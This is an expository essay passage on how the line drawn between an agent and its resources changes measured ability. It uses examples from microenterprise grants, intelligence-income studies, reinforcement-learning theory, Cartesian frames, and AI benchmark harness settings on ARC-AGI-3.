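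The two route planners compared earlier show that the direction of the exchange may change as well. If both programs' scores follow the trends in that comparison, program B needs about 19 seconds to match what program A does in one, but only about 52 seconds to match what A does in ten. A, in turn, would need about 10,000 seconds to match what B does in 1,000. So anyone who gives an exchange rate between design and computing time has to state the level of performance at which it applies.

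### Evidence from small firms

To fill in a table like the merchants' with real numbers, researchers need to change people's resources without changing their ability. A comparison of rich and poor owners can mix up the two, because able owners may already have attracted more capital. de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008), in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, solved this problem by giving out money at random in Sri Lanka. They followed 408 very small businesses, such as grocery stores, bicycle repairers and lace makers, for two years from April 2005. None had paid employees at the start, and all had less than about $1,000 of capital, not counting land and buildings.

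A computer chose which owners would receive a grant of 10,000 rupees (about $100) or 20,000 rupees. The smaller grant equaled about three months' profit for a typical firm. Half the grants were cash, and half were equipment or stock that the owners chose. On average, a grant of 10,000 rupees raised monthly profits by about 540 rupees. Some owners worked longer hours after receiving a grant. After allowing for the value of that time, de Mel and colleagues estimated a return on the extra capital of 4.6 to 5.3 percent a month, or about 55 to 63 percent a year. Banks and microfinance lenders charged about 12 to 20 percent a year after inflation.

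They measured the owners' ability by years of schooling and a memory test. An interviewer showed the owner a three-digit number, took it away, and asked for it ten seconds later. Owners who answered correctly went on to longer numbers, up to eleven digits, and the average owner managed about six. Among otherwise similar owners, each extra digit raised the monthly gain from a 10,000-rupee grant by 380 rupees, and each extra year of schooling raised it by 156 rupees. The average owner would gain about 530 rupees a month from the grant, so an otherwise average owner who remembered one more digit would gain about 910.

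This is good evidence that ability and money were complements in these firms. Because the grants were random, the researchers can be confident that money caused the extra profits. They can be less confident about the effect of ability, which nobody assigned at random. Owners with better memories may also have had better locations or more helpful relatives.

The grants raised profits substantially in firms owned by men but had no measurable effect in firms owned by women. In separate analyses of men and women, schooling made a clear difference only to the men's gains, and memory test scores only to the women's. Each group had only about 175 firms, so these contrasts are less certain than the overall result.

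de Mel and colleagues explain the link with ability by the difficulty of borrowing. In their model, an owner who can borrow freely keeps adding capital until the last rupee earns no more than the interest rate. Able owners then run larger businesses, but one more rupee earns the same for everyone. If owners can't borrow, able ones are further from the amount of capital they could use well, so a grant helps them more. A study of marginal returns in a place with good banks might therefore find that ability made no difference to them, even if it made a large difference to how much capital each owner had. Hanson's partial derivatives are informative about the next rupee, but they don't show how much ability contributed to the size of the business.

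Some of the gains came from other people's losses. The government limited the bamboo harvest, and bamboo workers who received grants apparently bought up the supplies, leaving less for their neighbours. In this trade, a grant increased the owner's power partly by reducing her rivals' power, so giving the same grant to every bamboo worker would have achieved less.

### Evidence from careers

Researchers can't assign intelligence at random, so research on whole careers relies on following people over time. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a meta-analysis, first published in 2007, of studies that tested people's intelligence at least three years before measuring their success. The studies came from the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. After correcting for measurement error, Strenze found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.56 with education,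 0.43 with occupation and 0.20 with income, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The income figure came from 31 samples with nearly 59,000 people. In the studies that tested people before the age of 19 and measured their success after 29, the correlation with income was 0.23.

The correlation between people's income and their parents' income was also 0.20. Giving intelligence and family money equal credit on this basis would repeat the mistake that Lewontin described. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so each predictor alone is associated with about 4 percent of the variation in income within these populations. The two also overlap, because parents with money can pay for schooling that raises a child's test score. A correlation also averages over rich and poor families, so it can't show whether intelligence is worth more to people who have money.

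Strenze discusses three explanations of the link between test scores and success. Intelligent people may be better at solving the problems that arise in their careers. A good home may raise both their scores and their later income. Or the score itself may help, because colleges and employers use tests to choose among applicants. In that case, a high score helps only where institutions recognise it. Strenze cites many studies in which intelligence still predicts success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income, and in which family background still matters after they allow for intelligence. Neither home background nor intelligence can therefore be the whole explanation.

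Strenze also compiled results from other meta-analyses, which show that intelligence predicts some kinds of success much better than others. Its correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance was 0.53, well above its correlation with income. Its correlation with becoming a leader in a group was 0.25, and with success in negotiation 0.07, though the negotiation figure came from only five studies. These results fit Patel's claim that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and suggest that doing a task well and getting paid for it depend on different things.

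All of this evidence concerns differences among humans, mostly those healthy enough to run a shop or hold a job. An ability that everyone shares explains none of these differences, even if everyone depends on it. For example, merchants couldn't trade without counting, but if they can all count, counting accounts for none of the variance in their success. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. We therefore can't use the correlation of 0.20 to estimate how much a mind far more or less capable than any human could earn.

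## Moving the boundary to see what changes

In the table of merchants, we assumed that a purse lies outside its owner, which hardly anyone would dispute. Merchants also rely on things that are harder to place. Suppose a skilled merchant has used an almanac of tides and market days for so long that, like Otto's notebook, it might count as part of her. We can check whether a verdict about her depends on where we draw the boundary by working it out twice, once with the almanac as part of her and once with it as something outside her.

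If all the merchants have equal purses, their chances of a profitable voyage are:

| | Without almanac | With almanac |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Skilled | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the almanac is part of the skilled merchant, we compare her with an unskilled merchant who has none, and she leads by 0.50 (0.90 − 0.40). If it is a resource, we have to equalise it, and she leads by 0.20 if neither merchant has one and by 0.45 if both do. Each figure suits a different employer. A shipowner who hires merchants with whatever they bring gains 0.50 by choosing her, but one who gives every merchant an almanac gains only 0.45. A shipowner trading on a coast that no almanac covers gains 0.20.

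Moving the boundary also changes how credit is divided. The merchant gets credit for the whole lead of 0.50 when the almanac is inside the boundary. When it is outside, averaging over the two orders gives 0.325 to skill and 0.175 to the almanac, so skill gets 65 percent of the credit.

Her chance of success with the almanac is 0.90 wherever we draw the boundary. She is also ahead of the unskilled merchant in all three comparisons, so the claim that she is the better merchant passes the test. How much better she is depends on the boundary, so a claim about the size of her advantage should specify which boundary it uses.

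Moving the boundary can even change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a third merchant has learned most of the tides by heart, and succeeds with probability 0.70 without an almanac and 0.75 with one. The skilled merchant beats him by 0.90 to 0.70 if her almanac counts as part of her and he has none, and by 0.90 to 0.75 if both have one. She loses by 0.60 to 0.70 if neither has one, so anyone who calls her the better merchant has to specify whether she has the almanac.

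### Moving a processing step

Machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty when they separate a program from the game it plays. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that learn to play video games. Programmers usually shrink the screen image before the learning program receives it. They can treat this step as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the program makes the same moves either way.

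Moving the boundary changes the optimal value function, which gives the highest total reward an agent could expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. Its values depend on what counts as a state, and two screens that differ at full resolution may look the same after shrinking.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and always predicts 0.5. If this limitation is treated as part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and every prediction is wrong by 0.5. If it is treated as part of the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward, whose true value is 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right.

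Theorists use results like this to guarantee a minimum average reward. In the example, the usual guarantee is 0.5 if the blindness is counted as part of the environment and −0.5 if it is counted as part of the agent, even though no reward is below zero. The learner averages 0.5 under both descriptions because it has only one action.

Jiang removes the discrepancy by changing the assumptions behind the guarantee. The new assumptions refer to situations only through the learner's own predictions, averaged over data that its possible policies could produce. A prediction of 0.5 is then acceptable because the average reward is 0.5, and the guarantee is the same for both boundaries.

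According to Jiang, the expected reward of a fixed policy from a fixed starting point never depends on the boundary, because a tester can run the policy many times and average the results. The merchant's 0.90 is a quantity of this kind, since anyone can count her successful voyages without deciding whether the almanac is part of her. A division of credit must depend on the boundary, because it concerns the parts on either side of it.

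The best achievable result does depend on the boundary. Jiang calls the extreme case, in which the environment contains no chance, "boundary 0". A modeller can redescribe any game of chance this way by supposing that all the random numbers exist before play begins and are part of the first state. In a game of guessing a fair coin toss, the best policy ordinarily wins half the time. Under boundary 0, the best policy always wins because the state already includes the result of the toss. No real player has this information, so a player who does as well as possible in the ordinary game seems mediocre when judged against the best policy under boundary 0.

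A boundary can also affect what one agent learns from another. Jiang shows that an expert's demonstrations may be completely useless to a learner who perceives less than the expert does. For example, an apprentice who never saw the almanac would see the merchant leave at dawn on some days and at noon on others, but wouldn't learn how to choose the time.

Jiang doesn't recommend giving up boundary-dependent methods, which make stronger assumptions and are mathematically easier to use. But anyone comparing two results from these methods needs to check that both use the same boundary.

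### Moving options across the line

In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, proposed a way to compare different boundaries around the same events. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present part of it for philosophers. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination:

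*a* · *e* = *w*

Here *a* is an option, *e* is a state of the environment and *w* is the resulting world. One of their examples is a driver choosing a road in uncertain weather. The numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The driver knows only the first two roads until she discovers the third, the countryside road, which adds a row to the table. The same row would appear if somebody had just built that road. The table therefore shows what she can do, but not whether the new option came from her own knowledge or from the road builders.

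Garrabrant's full framework includes an operation called externalizing, which moves one of the agent's choices into the environment. Suppose a dispatcher decides whether the driver takes the seaside road or goes inland. If the agent is the driver and the dispatcher together, the first table is correct. If the agent is the driver alone, she can only decide which road to take when the dispatcher sends her inland:

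| | Sea, rain | Sea, cloud | Sea, sun | Inland, any weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway if inland | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Countryside road if inland | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The second table needs only one inland column, because the weather makes no difference there. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns.

The two tables are not equivalent, although they have the same roads, weather and possible outcomes. The driver and dispatcher together can guarantee an outcome of 6 by choosing the countryside road. The driver alone can guarantee only 1, since the dispatcher may send her along the coast in the rain. The agent is therefore much less powerful if we draw the boundary around the employee instead of the firm.

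The boundary can move through several levels. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a corporation as an agent that contains smaller agents, such as its sales and finance departments. A personal assistant may be part of the sales department and the corporation, but not of the finance department.

An almanac gives a merchant new options by letting her action depend on a fact. Suppose the tide is right at either dawn or noon, with equal probability. Without an almanac, she has two options, leaving at dawn and leaving at noon. With one, she has four, since she can also leave when the tide is right or when it is wrong. One of the new options always works and the other never does, so somebody who picked among all four at random would do no better than without the almanac. The almanac's value depends on the merchant's skill in reading it, which would explain why it adds 0.30 to the skilled merchant's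 chances and only 0.05 to the unskilled one's.

Cartesian frames list an agent's options but don't describe how well it chooses among them. They also don't restrict where the boundary is drawn. Internalizing, the opposite of externalizing, gives the agent control over part of the environment, and the mathematics allows a frame in which the driver chooses the weather. The framework is useful for working out the consequences of a boundary that someone has already proposed.

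### Choosing which environments count

Even with a fixed boundary, the result may depend on the programming language used to describe environments. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description, and the description's length depends on the language. Theorists call the idealised computer that defines the language the *reference machine*.

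Changing the reference machine alters the length of every description by no more than a constant. This matters little to a program that only predicts sequences, because the change can cause only a limited number of extra errors. But a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. If another machine swapped the lengths of the 3-bit and 10-bit environments in the earlier example, the specialist would score 0.125, and the agent that was ahead would score only about 0.0004.

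*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that such reversals can be almost total. AIXI, a theoretical agent, by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but its score on another machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any policy that a computer could follow can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

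They illustrate the problem with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any policy, such as always staying in port, there is a possible environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. If the prior gives this environment enough weight, staying in port is the best policy unless the agent expects almost no reward there. An agent that plans with this prior will probably never learn whether the danger is real, because it would have to leave port to find out.

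Leike and Hutter's conclusion that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective" is too strong to describe every practical use of the score, because their proof relies on machines chosen to produce bad results. They acknowledge that the machine in a related proof is unnatural. Each agent would have a definite score if there were a good reason to prefer one machine, but they see no sign that anyone has found such a reason.

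Some rankings don't depend on the weights. Ann did better than Bob in both the poor world and the rich one, so no weighting of those two worlds could put Bob ahead. But Leike and Hutter show that, across all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. However foolish an agent is, some environment rewards its mistakes. A ranking that holds for all weights is therefore possible only over a narrower range of environments, such as the voyages that merchants actually make.

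### Is the line a convention?

The commenter who proposed the transplant test thought that the line between intelligence and wealth might be conventional in difficult cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives a reason to suspect that it is conventional in every case. Traditional models of rational choice, like Legg and Hutter's formula, put the agent outside its environment, but a real agent is a physical system inside the world, with parts that can change. On this view, the merchant's illness and the loss of her almanac are both physical events that make her worse at trading.

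But a boundary between an agent and its resources can be useful even though the laws of physics don't define it. They don't define the boundary of a ship either, and a buyer can still find out what the sale includes.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame", their term for a set of prior commitments. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can't check any of these four conditions without a prior commitment.

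The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates how an agent's boundary can move. The stick may count as part of how the person acts and observes, depending on the activity. An observer has to choose which causes to include in the model before deciding whether a system is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test for agents.

Goals are hard to identify because almost any behaviour fits some goal. An observer could describe a rock as trying to roll downhill, or say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour. Adaptation is similarly hard to identify. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change.

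Agency requires all four conditions, so if they all depend on a frame, agency does too. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument is a good reason to state a frame whenever one calls something an agent. But they also call the choice of commitments arbitrary, which doesn't follow from there being several possible boundaries.

The choice of boundary is arbitrary only if the possible boundaries serve the purpose equally well. Abel and colleagues show that more than one is plausible, which is a weaker claim. They also mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should describe something as having goals when doing so is useful, and suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Someone who wants predictions would then have a reason to choose the frame that predicts better.

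The almanac shows how two boundaries can differ in this respect. Suppose a thief takes it before the merchant's next 100 voyages. A forecaster who treats it as a permanent part of her will expect about 90 successes, while one who tracks it separately will expect about 60, which is much more accurate. If the merchant still has her almanac, a forecaster who ignores almanacs altogether makes the opposite mistake, expecting 60 successes instead of 90.

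Tracking the almanac separately never makes the forecast worse, but it requires an extra piece of information. If the merchant has her almanac on 95 voyages out of 100, her overall success rate is 0.885, so treating the almanac as part of her is a reasonable approximation. The approximation gets worse the more often they are apart. A forecaster therefore has a practical reason to draw a boundary between two things only if they are often apart.

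Abel and colleagues could rightly reply that an interest in prediction is itself a commitment, and that a judge awarding a prize may need a different boundary from a forecaster. But a boundary chosen for one purpose is not arbitrary just because another purpose would favour a different one. It is arbitrary only in the sense that the system does not determine it by itself.

Choosing a boundary also doesn't let anyone choose the facts that follow from it. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and standing still relative to a passenger. People can pick either reference point, but their choice then determines the speed. Similarly, someone who compares the merchants without almanacs has to accept a lead of 0.20, even if a larger one would be more convenient.

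### One model with two scores

The choice of boundary can greatly change an AI model's score, as a test in September 2026 shows. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives two main scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for the same model on the same day.

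The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games and controls what information it keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations.

The two main scores differ in another respect, because Astra used its "max" reasoning setting for the first and "high" for the second. ARC Prize also published results for both harnesses at the same settings, including these:

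| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |

The harness also affects how much extra reasoning appears to help. Raising reasoning from low to max adds about 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter, partly because the Provider Adapter scores are already close to 100 percent and have little room to rise.

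*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained the effect of memory using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

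This stored reasoning resembles Otto's notebook, since the model produced it and uses it to continue its own work. OpenAI argues that tests should include the stored reasoning because it trains its models to use it and provides it in its products. That is a good argument if the test is meant to show how the model will perform for a customer, although OpenAI also benefits from a boundary that raises its scores. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models through the same interface, and plans to report results for both harnesses.

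The same interface may still affect some models more than others. A model that relies on stored reasoning will lose more when that reasoning is removed than one that writes good notes. Similarly, taking away all the almanacs hurts the skilled merchant far more than the one who memorized the tides.

Some people compared the models using a different harness for each. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent. Astra had the Provider Adapter and Sol had the Standard harness, which is like comparing a merchant who has an almanac with one who doesn't. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8, so Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55. Subtracting Sol's 38.3 percent from Astra's 99.9 doesn't show the lead when both have better memory, because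 the two scores come from different sets of games.

Astra ranks above Sol in both of TNW's comparisons. Whether it has exhausted the benchmark depends on the harness, because it scored 99.9 percent with one, which leaves almost no room to improve, and 62.7 percent with the other. It is harder to say whether Astra outperforms people with both harnesses. Players score higher when they need fewer moves relative to a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. Astra's 62.7 percent is higher, but it comes from the other set of games.

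ARC Prize also tested Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for route-finding, combat and moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The cost of a human player also depends on the boundary. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy a tester's brain uses in one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The payment is about 19,000 times the electricity cost because it covers the tester's time, not just the brain's energy use.
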